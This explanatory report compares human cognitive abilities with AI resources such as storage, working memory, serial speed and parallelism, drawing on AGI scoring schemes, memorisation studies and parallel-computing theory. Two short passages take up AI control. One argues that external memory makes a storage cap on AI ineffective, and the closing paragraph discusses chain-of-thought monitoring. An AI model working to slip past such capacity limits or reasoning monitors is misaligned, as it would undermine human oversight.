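The most influential list of abilities is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model of human intelligence. Raymond Cattell and John Horn distinguished fluid reasoning from crystallised knowledge, and Horn later added more abilities. In 1993 Carroll proposed a hierarchy with *g* at the top, eight broad abilities below it, and more than 70 narrow abilities below those. Kevin McGrew combined the two models in 1997, as *Giftedness* recounts.

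Psychologists have kept revising the list. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* counts 17 broad abilities, and according to *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, leading CHC researchers think the evidence supports perhaps 20. Researchers once classed working memory as a narrow ability and now class it as a broad one. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* describes how new evidence led researchers to split long-term retrieval into learning efficiency and retrieval fluency. The core of the list is more stable, since Horn and Carroll arrived at essentially the same eight to ten broad abilities using different approaches.

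They disagreed about *g*. Horn considered it a statistical abstraction that matched no real ability or mechanism in the brain. Carroll thought it might reflect something biological that affects how efficiently a person processes information, but *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* quotes him conceding that it could be "merely a mathematical artifact". The broad abilities may not have separate mechanisms in the brain either, because CHC separates them by how people's test scores correlate.

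*A Definition of AGI* adapts CHC to machines. It lists ten abilities, each worth 10 points, so that a total of 100 would match a highly proficient, well-educated adult. Two OpenAI models scored as follows:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
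| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The *A Definition of AGI* website lists no scores for later models, and the leading systems of late 2026 would presumably score higher in several rows.

On this list, long-term storage means the ability to take in something new and still have it later, such as the name of a person the user mentioned yesterday. Facts from training count towards knowledge and retrieval instead, so a model can hold an enormous number of facts in its parameters and still score zero for storage.

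Burnell and colleagues' framework for Google DeepMind lists ten faculties. The first eight are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting habitual responses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of the first eight.

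In their test protocol, evaluators first give the system many tasks for each faculty, ideally private ones that it can't have seen in training. An independent party checks the tasks and results. The evaluators then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of an upper secondary education. Finally, they rank the system among these people on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues think a system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, and that one below the median on any faculty would probably struggle in some.

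Much of the framework is still a plan. When Burnell and colleagues announced it in March 2026, they said good tests were especially scarce for five faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Half of the profile will be hard to fill in until such tests exist, and Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new ones.

### How the lists correspond

The table below matches this report's five features with the nearest entries in the two lists of abilities for AI systems.

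| Resource | Nearest of the ten abilities in the AGI score | Nearest faculty in Google DeepMind's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | General knowledge; long-term memory storage and retrieval | Memory; learning |
| Working memory | Working memory | Working memory, as one of the executive functions; attention capacity |
| Serial speed | Speed, in part | None (measured across all the faculties) |
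| Parallelism | None | None |
| Bandwidth | Reading and writing speed, as parts of speed | None (perception and generation depend on it) |
| None | Reasoning; mathematics; most of reading and writing, visual and auditory processing | Reasoning; metacognition; planning and other executive functions; problem solving; social cognition |

Only the two kinds of memory have fairly close counterparts in both lists. Parallelism has none, probably because psychologists designed their tests for individuals, and researchers can't add processing hardware to a person. The last row contains most of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. These abilities need memory and computation, but they also depend on how the system uses both, so a hardware specification isn't enough to determine them.

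Even the close matches are only approximate. Adding RAM to a computer only gives it more room to hold information, but working memory in the DeepMind framework means manipulating information for a purpose, which also takes attention and sometimes reasoning.

### What separability requires

For two features to be fully separable, three things have to be true:

- *Separate measurement:* one can measure each feature without the other affecting the score.
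- *Independent variation:* one feature can change while the other stays the same.
- *Separate effects:* a given change in one feature improves results by the same amount whatever the level of the other.

Resources can be measured separately, since the number of bytes on a disk doesn't depend on the speed of the processor. Abilities are harder to separate. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text but only 2 out of 10 for working memory overall, because most of the points were for remembering images and sounds. It couldn't perceive either, so it lost points for memory as well as for vision and hearing. GPT-5 could handle much longer texts but got the same 2 points for text, and the improvement was counted under reading instead. Burnell and colleagues expect similar trouble in separating learning from memory. They suggest looking for failures specific to one of them, such as a system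 that recalls old facts perfectly well but can't update them.

Features can be more or less independent of each other. In people, the broad abilities all correlate positively, but *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* notes that they remain partly distinguishable. Height and weight are likewise distinct, even though taller people tend to be heavier. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the mathematics score rose from 4 to 10 while the scores for speed and long-term storage didn't change, so a developer can evidently improve some abilities without improving others.

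In hardware, the number of computing elements and the speed of communication between them are independent when the system is small, but constrain each other as it grows. Bostrom calculates how large a brain could be if a signal had to travel between any two points and back within 10 milliseconds. At 120 metres per second, a signal covers 1.2 metres in that time, so the brain could be at most 60 centimetres across. Adding more neurons beyond that size would mean packing them more tightly, speeding up the signals or accepting longer delays.

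Separate effects are the hardest condition to meet and the most important for predicting results. The condition fails when features depend on each other. For example, a faster processor doesn't help a program that spends all its time waiting for data. It also fails when one feature can substitute for another.

### When memory replaces speed

The subset-sum problem is a good example of such substitution because we can count both the steps and the memory. The task is to find a subset of a list of whole numbers that adds up to a given target. If the list has 40 numbers, each is either in the subset or out of it, so there are 2^40 possible subsets, or about 1.1 trillion. A program that checks them one by one needs almost no memory, but at a billion subsets per second it would take up to about 18 minutes.

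*Faster Space-Efficient Algorithms for Subset Sum, k-Sum and Related Problems* (2016) explains a much faster method that Horowitz and Sahni published in 1974. The program splits the list into two halves of 20 numbers and stores the sum of every subset of each half, which makes 2^20, or about a million, entries per half. It subtracts each sum in the first half from the target and looks for the result among the sums of the second half.

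For example, suppose the list is 3, 5, 8 and 14, and the target is 19. The first half, 3 and 5, gives the sums 0, 3, 5 and 8. The second half, 8 and 14, gives 0, 8, 14 and 22. The program first tries 0, which requires 19 from the second set of sums, but 19 isn't there. It then tries 3, which requires 16, and that isn't there either. Next it tries 5, which requires 14. That is there, so the answer is 5 + 14.

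For 40 numbers, sorting the second list takes roughly 20 million comparisons. Each look-up in a sorted list of a million takes about 20 comparisons, because each one halves the remaining part, so a million look-ups take another 20 million. The program therefore takes a few tens of millions of steps instead of a trillion, and at a billion steps per second it would finish in about a twentieth of a second. The two lists take up about 17 megabytes at eight bytes per sum. A machine without enough memory for the lists, checking subsets one by one, would have to be more than 20,000 times as fast to finish in the same time.

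Intermediate amounts of memory help too. *Improving Lagarias-Odlyzko Algorithm For Average-Case Subset Sum* (2024) gives the trade-off that Schroeppel and Shamir discovered. With *n* numbers and room for *S* entries, their method takes about 2^*n*/*S*² steps, as long as *S* is no more than 2^(*n*/4). For 40 numbers, this gives:

| Entries stored | Approximate steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 trillion |
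| 32 | 1.1 billion |
| 1,024 | 1 million |

The formula leaves out factors that grow relatively slowly with *n*, so the real numbers would be somewhat higher. Up to 1,024 entries, each doubling of the memory cuts the number of steps to a quarter. Beyond that, more memory hardly helps. Horowitz and Sahni's method uses about a thousand times as much memory and is not much faster. *Subset Sum in Time 2^(n/2) / poly(n)* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) gave the first improvement on that method's worst-case running time, by a factor that grows only slightly faster than the square root of *n*.

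The value of doubling a machine's memory depends on how much it already has and which program it runs. A program that checks every subset gains nothing. A program that uses Schroeppel and Shamir's method becomes four times as fast if it had room for 500 entries, but gains nothing if it had room for 2,000. Memory and speed can be measured separately and varied independently here, but their effects are still not separate.

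### Substitution in minds and totals

Sotala suggests that extra parallel power could act like a larger working memory in a digital mind, letting it follow more trains of thought and weigh more considerations at once, though it might not make the mind faster. If so, an observer could not tell from the mind's decisions alone whether it had more processors or more memory.

Language models already make such substitutions. A model that can't retain anything new can still work on a large program if someone puts the entire code into its context window, so working memory substitutes for long-term storage. A model with an unreliable memory for facts can look them up. *A Definition of AGI* calls these workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that they hide weaknesses and make systems seem more general than they are. Long contexts, for example, take a lot of computation and don't scale to tasks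 that require weeks of accumulated experience. For a short task, though, the workaround may be all the user needs.

Any total has to make some assumption about substitution. A plain average assumes that 10 extra points on one ability always make up for the loss of 10 on another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that excellent mathematics can't compensate for having no long-term memory. He proposes using a family of averages:

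*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores, and *p* determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. At *p* = 0, where the formula is undefined, Fourati uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. For scores of 90% and 10%, the ordinary average is 50%, the geometric mean is 30%, and the result at *p* = −1 is 18%. His final measure averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24%. The 58% is GPT-5's total in an earlier version of the scores.

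The objection to plain averages is sound, but these numbers depend heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces the zero with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing it with one hundredth would have given about 39%, and no test of long-term memory is precise enough to tell a millionth from a hundredth. He also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because those scores would change if the puzzles were easier.

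*A Definition of AGI* compares a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest part. This comparison is hard to reconcile with the paper's own examples of strengths making up for weaknesses, unless the limiting part depends on the task. A model with no long-term storage can answer a single question about tax law as well as one that remembers every previous client, but it needs someone to keep notes for it if it has to manage one client's affairs for a year.

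## How are storage and working memory measured?

The size of a language model's file sets an upper limit on how much information the model can store. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 16 gigabytes, so it can store at most that much, and may store much less. The length of the context window can overstate a model's working memory, because a model can accept far more text than it makes good use of.

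### Counting the bits in the parameters

Measuring how much of its training text a model can recite is a natural but imperfect test of storage. A correct output may come from a general skill, since a model can get a sum right without ever having seen it. A model can also retain part of a passage without being able to recite it.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by training models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, each chosen with equal probability from a list of 2,048. Each token therefore contains 11 bits, since 2^11 = 2,048, and each string contains 704 bits. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has stored something about them.

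The model's predictions show how much it has stored. If the model gives the correct token a probability of *p*, a suitable code can record that token in −log₂ *p* bits. A model that guesses at random gives every token a probability of 1 in 2,048, so each token takes 11 bits and a 64-token string takes 704. If training raises the probability of each correct token in a string to ½, recording the string takes only 64 bits, so the other 640 must be in the model. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over all the strings, then repeated the experiment with more strings until the total stopped rising.

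For models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the added precision stored no extra information. These figures are lower bounds, because a better training method might store more.

At 3.6 bits each, 8 billion parameters hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, which is less than a quarter of the 16-gigabyte file. This assumes that the ratio still holds for a model at least 400 times as large as those in the experiment. Morris and colleagues mention a real model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens. That leaves about one bit of storage for every 500 tokens, too little to keep most of the text word for word. In their experiments with real text, models memorised individual passages until they ran out of room, and then began to learn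 general patterns. However, *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) notes that commercial models can recite much of the first Harry Potter book when given its opening words, presumably because the text appears so often in their training data.

### Why the estimates differ

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier found that models can store 2 bits per parameter, by teaching them invented facts. They made up people, gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, and described them in ordinary English. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so specifying one takes about 16 bits. Specifying all six details takes about 48 bits per person, not counting the name. Allen-Zhu and Li then calculated the fewest bits a model would have to store to be as accurate as it was.

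The figure from random strings measures how much a model retains in any form, including useless half-remembered strings, while the figure from biographies measures how many facts it can state correctly. With some further training, the models trained on biographies could also answer questions about these people. Some of their parameters were presumably used to learn English. The lower figure is probably the better guide to what a system can do with its knowledge, and by that figure the model with 8 billion parameters could store 2 gigabytes.

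The models reached 2 bits when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. With 100 exposures, they stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge when seven-eighths of the training text was junk as they did without the junk. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, like the name of a reliable website, raised this to half. Two models of the same size can therefore differ about tenfold in how much they know.

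Other set-ups give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' method with random labels and got 0.78 bits. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train on top of a finished model, and got 2.0 bits for one model. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest model that could learn a list of random facts perfectly.

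| Source | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.5–3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, all recalled correctly | 2.0–2.2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random strings, in an adapter | 2.0 |
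| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 |

Measured capacity also depends on which parameters one counts. In Basareh and colleagues' largest test, the model had to learn 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits. The smallest model that succeeded had about 316,000 parameters in a table with one row for each name, and 4,617 elsewhere. That is 2.2 bits per parameter with the table and about 152 without it. Basareh and colleagues suggest that language models may be able to store far more than earlier estimates implied. That claim seems too strong, because the table is part of the model and their own figure for all the parameters levels off near 2 bits each.

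*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the likely range at 2 to 4 bits. It uses the relationship to estimate undisclosed model sizes from the number of facts each model stores.

The number of bits a system stores doesn't determine how many questions it can answer. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, compares a multiplication table with a rule for multiplying. A table for numbers up to 10 has 100 entries, and one for numbers up to 100 has 10,000, but the rule stays the same length however large the numbers get. Capacity is separate from the speed of learning. *Meta-memorization* found that larger models need to see a string fewer times to memorise it, and that practice at memorising random strings makes new ones quicker to learn.

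### How much does the brain store?

Estimates of the human brain's storage capacity range from about 1 gigabyte to 125 terabytes. Alan Turing gave this range in 1950, as 10^10 to 10^15 bits, and leaned towards the lower end. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) quote him in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* and add their own calculation. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with about 5,000 synapses (connections) each, or 5 × 10^14 synapses. At one bit per synapse, that is about 60 terabytes. The one-bit assumption is weak because neuroscientists don't know how synapses encode information. Some synapses can hold several bits, and they aren't fully independent of each other.

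*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) starts from what people know instead. It assumes that about a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge a language model has, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold 10^11 bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. Someone who permanently retained 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount. The upper limit was raised to about 100 gigabytes in 2024, after a reader brought up Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word.

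The estimates are so far apart partly because counting synapses estimates the brain's capacity, while the essay estimates its useful contents. The essay also offers a plausible guess that synapses calculate as well as store, so a fact used in a thousand calculations might need a thousand synapses.

A model with a trillion parameters would hold 450 gigabytes at 3.6 bits per parameter. This is more than the essay's revised limit for a person but less than 1% of the estimate based on synapses, so we don't know whether the largest models can store more than a person can.

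### Span and n-back tests

Psychologists often measure working memory with span tasks, in which a person repeats longer and longer lists until they make mistakes. In an *n*-back task, the person sees one item at a time and says whether it matches the one *n* steps earlier. For example, in a 2-back task with the letters K, T, R, T, the second T is a match. The person must keep updating what they remember, because each new letter has to be compared with a different earlier one. In people, scores on these tests correlate with reasoning ability.

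In 1956 George Miller put the number of items people can hold in mind at about seven, give or take two. In 2001 Nelson Cowan argued that the limit is closer to four when people can't rehearse or group the items. Both limits are counted in chunks, which are units a person already knows. Someone who reads the digits 1-9-4-5-2-0-0-1 as the years 1945 and 2001 has to remember two chunks instead of eight.

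Text in a context window stays in view, so a window of a million tokens, such as the one Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists for that model, is not comparable to a memory for a million items. Similarly, a person with a 500-page book open does not have a working memory of 500 pages. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore argues that the usual tests measure use of the context window, not working memory. A proper test would need information that appears nowhere in the text. For example, one could ask a model to think of a number without writing it down, then check whether its answers to questions about the number are consistent.

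*WMIP* (2026) cites research in which language models matched or exceeded typical human scores on span tasks, where they can reread the list. Models have done worse on *n*-back, although it is unclear whether memory is the reason. Gong and colleagues concluded in 2024 that GPT-3.5 had a working memory limit of about three, similar to that of people. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) disputes this. Weak models made the errors expected from doing the task with a different *n*, and GPT-3.5 tended to start correctly and drift to another task as its mistakes accumulated. If so, the score reflects how well the model followed the instructions more than it reflects working memory.

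*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) examined the internal representations of 15 models while they did the task. In a 2-back task with the letters R, T, M, R, a model should compare the last letter with T, but the earlier R may lead it to answer "match". Removing the identity of the irrelevant letters from the representations improved performance in 42 of 43 cases. Making the models focus more sharply on the right position hardly helped. So the models seem to have had the right letter available, but the other letters interfered with it. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the leading models of 2026 may not have this problem.

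*Unable to Forget* (2025) tests for similar interference when information keeps changing. The model reads a stream in which the entry for "visual art" is first Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat, then seascape, mixed in with updates to other entries. It then has to give the latest value. All the values are in the context window, so the difficulty is ignoring the old ones.

### How much of the context window do models use?

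Researchers sometimes call the longest text at which a model still performs acceptably its effective context length. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models on texts from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. They averaged each model's scores over all lengths up to a limit. When they raised the limit from 128,000 tokens to 1 million, the overall score fell by 24% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5%, but one version of GLM-4.7 lost 60.5%. Some of this loss occurred because some models' context windows were too short for the longer texts, and the researchers cut out the middle of any text that didn't fit.

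The effect also depended on the task. GPT-5.2 scored 98 out of 100 at learning from examples in the text, even with the higher limit, but its scores fell from 88 to 47 for finding specific items and from 75 to 31 for answering questions. A single effective length for GPT-5.2 would therefore be badly wrong for at least one of these tasks.

Models can struggle with shorter texts too. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents, and the median model's score fell by 10.4 percentage points when the text grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Much of the drop came from invented answers about things that weren't in the documents.

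The best models have since become much better at finding items. OpenAI's retrieval test hides eight very similar items in a long text, such as eight poems on the same topic, and asks for one of them, such as the fourth. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of up to 1 million. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.8% on the longest texts.

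Working with the information remains harder than finding it. GraphWalks fills the window with a long list of links between points. In one version, the model must find all the points that link directly to a given point, which it can do by searching the list. In another, it must find the points it can reach in a certain number of steps, so the result of each step determines what to look for next. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, reports that the model scored 97.5 on the first version and 79.4 on the second at 1 million tokens. At 256,000 tokens, it scored 91.1 on the second. If 85 counts as acceptable, its effective length is at least a million tokens for finding direct links, but between 256,000 and a million for following links step by step.

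The distinction between storage and working memory resembles the one psychologists draw between holding information and manipulating it. In the hidden-token game that Haznitrama and colleagues used, even the best models sometimes reopened boxes that the move history showed to be empty or used up. Weaker models more often named boxes that didn't exist or gave answers the program couldn't read, which are not memory failures.

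### Paper, files and notes

People extend their working memory by writing things down, and models can do the same. *WMIP* gives a model the starting values of three named quantities and a series of changes, then asks for one final value. Suppose Ann has 4 coins, gains 3 and loses 1, while similar changes happen to Bob and Cem. A model with room for only a short answer has to work out Ann's total of 6 without writing anything down. If it can write out each step, it only has to read the last total and apply the next change. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4 and the larger Llama 3 could keep track of up to ten updates this way. Older and smaller models lost track, though they could also write notes.

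Notes can also outlast the context window. OpenAI's coding tool lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes from one window to the next and search the earlier windows. The model and its notes together can hold far more than a million tokens, but the model still has to find the right note when it needs it.

The measured value therefore depends on what one counts as part of the system. In the hidden-token game, people averaged 0.90 without a written record of the moves and 0.98 with one. Comparing the 0.90 with the score of a model that had the record would be misleading.

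The difference can be much larger for AI systems. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments. Simon Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the test's standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's, with the same parameters in both cases. OpenAI's version kept the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, so the model could build on earlier work. It also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000.

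External memory also undermines attempts to limit a system's power by limiting its storage. Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose that a safe human-level AI should have no more than 10 gigabytes, because with more it could store a copy of Wikipedia. But a system with internet access can read Wikipedia without storing it, so the limit would work only if it also covered the external data the system can reach.

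### What to fix before testing

A tester should decide in advance which tools and records the system may use, and give people the same ones if the aim is to compare them with the system. If the aim is to predict how well the system will do a job, the test should allow the tools and records it will have on that job.

A memory test also has to limit time, since extra steps can make up for missing memory. For a language model, this mostly means limiting how much it can write. *WMIP* allows 16 tokens for an answer, while Minerva, an otherwise similar test, allows 4,096, which is enough to write out every step.

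The format of the questions and answers can change which model scores higher. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models text versions of Raven's puzzles. When the models chose from eight answers, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 56% and GPT-5 solved 54%. When they had to write their own answers, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 38.5% and GPT-5 solved 60.5%.

Finally, the tester has to define an item. Suppose someone can repeat seven random digits, or five random words from a list of 1,000. The digits are more items but contain less information, about 23 bits compared with about 50 for the words. For models, a tokenizer may also split a long number into several tokens but keep a common word as one. The best comparison between people and models would use the same random lists for both and report the results in bits as well as items.

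## How do serial speed, parallelism and bandwidth differ?

Doubling a computer's serial speed halves the time for any computation that doesn't have to wait for data. Doubling its parallelism helps only where steps don't depend on each other. Neither change helps much if bandwidth is too low to deliver the data in time. AI hardware is strongest on parallelism, so a language model can handle thousands of conversations at once, but it can't work through one problem thousands of times as fast.

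### Total work and the longest chain

Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, which one person has to do one after another. Four people can add four pairs at the same time, then add the four results in pairs, then add the last two. They still do seven additions, but they finish in three rounds. Computer scientists call the total number of steps the work and the longest chain of dependent steps the depth. For 1,024 numbers, the work is 1,023 additions and the depth is ten, so extra helpers can't reduce it below ten rounds.

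*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many of the blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others. Many easy puzzles may take as much work in total as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

Most real tasks are a mixture. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl drew attention to how much the indivisible part matters. If *N* workers can share a fraction *p* of the work equally, and one worker has to do the rest alone, then:

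speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

Suppose a job takes one worker 100 hours, and 95 hours of the work can be divided among more workers. With 1,000 workers, the divided part takes less than six minutes, but the other five hours remain. The whole job takes about 5.1 hours, so it is done about 20 times as fast.

| Workers | Hours needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 6.9 |
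| 100 | 5.95 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.095 | 19.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0001 | 20.0 |

Going from 1,000 workers to a million makes the job only 2% faster. If instead one of the 1,000 workers could do the indivisible part twice as fast, the job would take about 2.6 hours, and the speed-up would nearly double. The law overstates the speed-up from adding workers, since it assumes that they lose no time coordinating, whether they are processors, people or AI agents.

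In 1988 John Gustafson pointed out that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs. Suppose the indivisible part stays at five hours but the rest grows to 95,000 hours. Then 1,000 workers need 100 hours and one worker needs 95,005, so the speed-up is 950. AI developers have likewise used parallel hardware more to train larger models than to train the same model sooner.

Serial speed can replace parallelism, but often not vice versa. Given enough memory, one worker who is 1,000 times as fast can do anything 1,000 ordinary workers can do in the same time.

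### Inherently serial problems

A list of numbers can be added in parallel by summing pairs at the same time and then summing the results in pairs, though the task looks serial until someone thinks of this. Some other tasks seem to have no parallel method.

Liu and colleagues count a problem as parallel if the number of rounds needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the input size, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size itself. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, and that of two million is about 21, so doubling a large input adds relatively few rounds. They call all other problems inherently serial.

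The circuit value problem is a good candidate for a problem with no fast parallel method. The task is to find the output of a circuit of logic gates, given a diagram of the circuit and the values on its input wires. Each gate is easy to work out once the gates feeding into it have values, but skipping ahead is difficult. Computer scientists have shown that if this problem had a fast parallel method, so would every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. Most of them think that is very unlikely, and the results of Liu and colleagues depend on the assumption that it is false.

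Very simple systems can be just as hard to predict. Rule 110 updates a row of cells, each 0 or 1. In the next row, a cell is 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour was 1, unless it and both its neighbours were 1. Starting from 00001, the next rows are 00011, 00111, 01101 and 11111. Nobody knows a general way to find a cell in the thousandth row much faster than by working through the rows before it.

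Parallelism still helps a lot here. Working out 1,000 rows of 1,000 cells takes one processor a million steps, but 1,000 processors can do a whole row at once and finish in 1,000 steps. Under Liu and colleagues' assumption, though, even vastly more processors could not in general reduce this to around 20 steps.

Guessing can get around this limit, but it requires an enormous number of processors. Suppose a calculation is a chain of 40 steps, each with a yes-or-no result. About a trillion processors could each be given a different sequence of results and check all 40 steps at once. The processor with the correct sequence would have the answer almost immediately. A chain of 80 steps would require a trillion times as many processors.

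Liu and colleagues argue that many practical problems are inherently serial, including physical simulation, planning a series of decisions and answering mathematical questions. Their case is stronger for simulation than for school mathematics, because colliding billiard balls can in principle carry out any computation. A word problem resembles a small circuit, with each sum using earlier results, but it typically has only a few steps, and the theory describes what happens as problems grow without limit. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory concerns the hardest cases. A parallel method may handle most of the cases that come up, or give a good enough approximate answer.

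### Why clock rate is not thinking speed

A chip's clock runs millions of times faster than neurons fire, but the chip doesn't think millions of times as fast. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay from the time when the H100 was Nvidia's newest AI chip, explains why. A clock cycle is far too short for any useful piece of thinking. Language models spend most of their computation multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, and even one such multiplication takes thousands of cycles. The essay gives these approximate times for the A100, an earlier Nvidia chip:

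| Event | Time | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| One clock cycle | 0.7 nanoseconds | 1 |
| Access to the nearest cache (small, fast memory) | 21 nanoseconds | 30 |
| Fastest possible matrix multiplication | 4.5 microseconds | 6,300 |
| Matrix multiplication that uses the chip efficiently | 100 microseconds | 141,000 |
| One token from a typical large model | 20 milliseconds | 28 million |

The last row assumes about 100 layers with two multiplications each. These 200 multiplications have to happen one after another, so each token takes 20 milliseconds and the model can produce 50 tokens per second in a conversation. The chip can work on many conversations during those 20 milliseconds, but this doesn't make any single conversation faster.

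The figure of 50 tokens per second is less of a physical limit than the essay suggests. If each multiplication took 4.5 microseconds instead of 100, the delays would add up to 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens per second. Much of the chip would sit idle, so each token would cost more. The speed users get is therefore partly a commercial choice. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model that runs at more than 1,000 tokens per second on chips designed for speed. Even at that rate, a chip goes through about a million cycles per token.

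The brain makes up for slow steps with parallelism. Suppose someone reacts to an event in 300 milliseconds, and the signal to the muscles takes 100 milliseconds of that. If each neuron needs about 5 milliseconds to respond to the one before, the brain has time for only about 40 steps in a row. It can recognise the event and choose a response in so few steps because billions of neurons work at once.

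The essay puts the brain's total computation at around 10^15 operations per second, similar to an H100, although the brain uses 20 watts and the chip 700. Its conclusion that there is "no meaningful sense" in which language models think faster than people goes too far. As a reader objected, what matters is how quickly a system finishes a task, and models write text far faster than people do. According to another comment, the size of the advantage varies enormously. Computers are at least 10 billion times as fast as people at multiplying large numbers, but a model at 50 tokens per second is only about 20 times as fast as a quick typist. The advantage can even be negative. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers needed far more thinking time than the best humans to play at their level. So a comparison of speed has to specify a task and a standard of quality.

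Adding parallelism can also reduce serial speed. One reader proposed giving every connection in a network its own multiplier, so that a network like the brain could run a million times as fast. Someone replied that 10^15 multipliers, packed as densely as on an H100, would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes about three microseconds to travel one kilometre, so the whole chip could not stay synchronised at more than 300,000 cycles per second. Giving regions of the chip separate clocks would speed up local work, but results would take as long as before to cross the chip.

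### How many steps a language model takes

A language model's layers run one after another, so a model with 100 layers can do at most 100 layers' worth of sequential computation before producing a token. Making the layers wider adds parallel calculations but doesn't increase the number of sequential steps. Liu and colleagues cite proofs that a model with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can't solve inherently serial problems of every size in a single pass, unless its width grows exponentially.

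Depth can matter in practice. Liu and colleagues report that a network with eight layers of 256 units controlled a simulated humanoid better than one with four layers of 4,096 units. The deeper network had roughly a hundredth as many connections.

Written reasoning lengthens the chain of serial steps. If a model with 100 layers writes 1,000 tokens before answering, the longest possible chain grows from 100 layers to 100,000. The useful chain is usually much shorter, because many tokens only finish a word or a phrase.

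In a standard model, information moves only upwards through the layers, even when it passes from one token's calculations to the next. It can return to the bottom layer only as a written token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore argues that long serial chains have to pass through the written reasoning, where people can read them.

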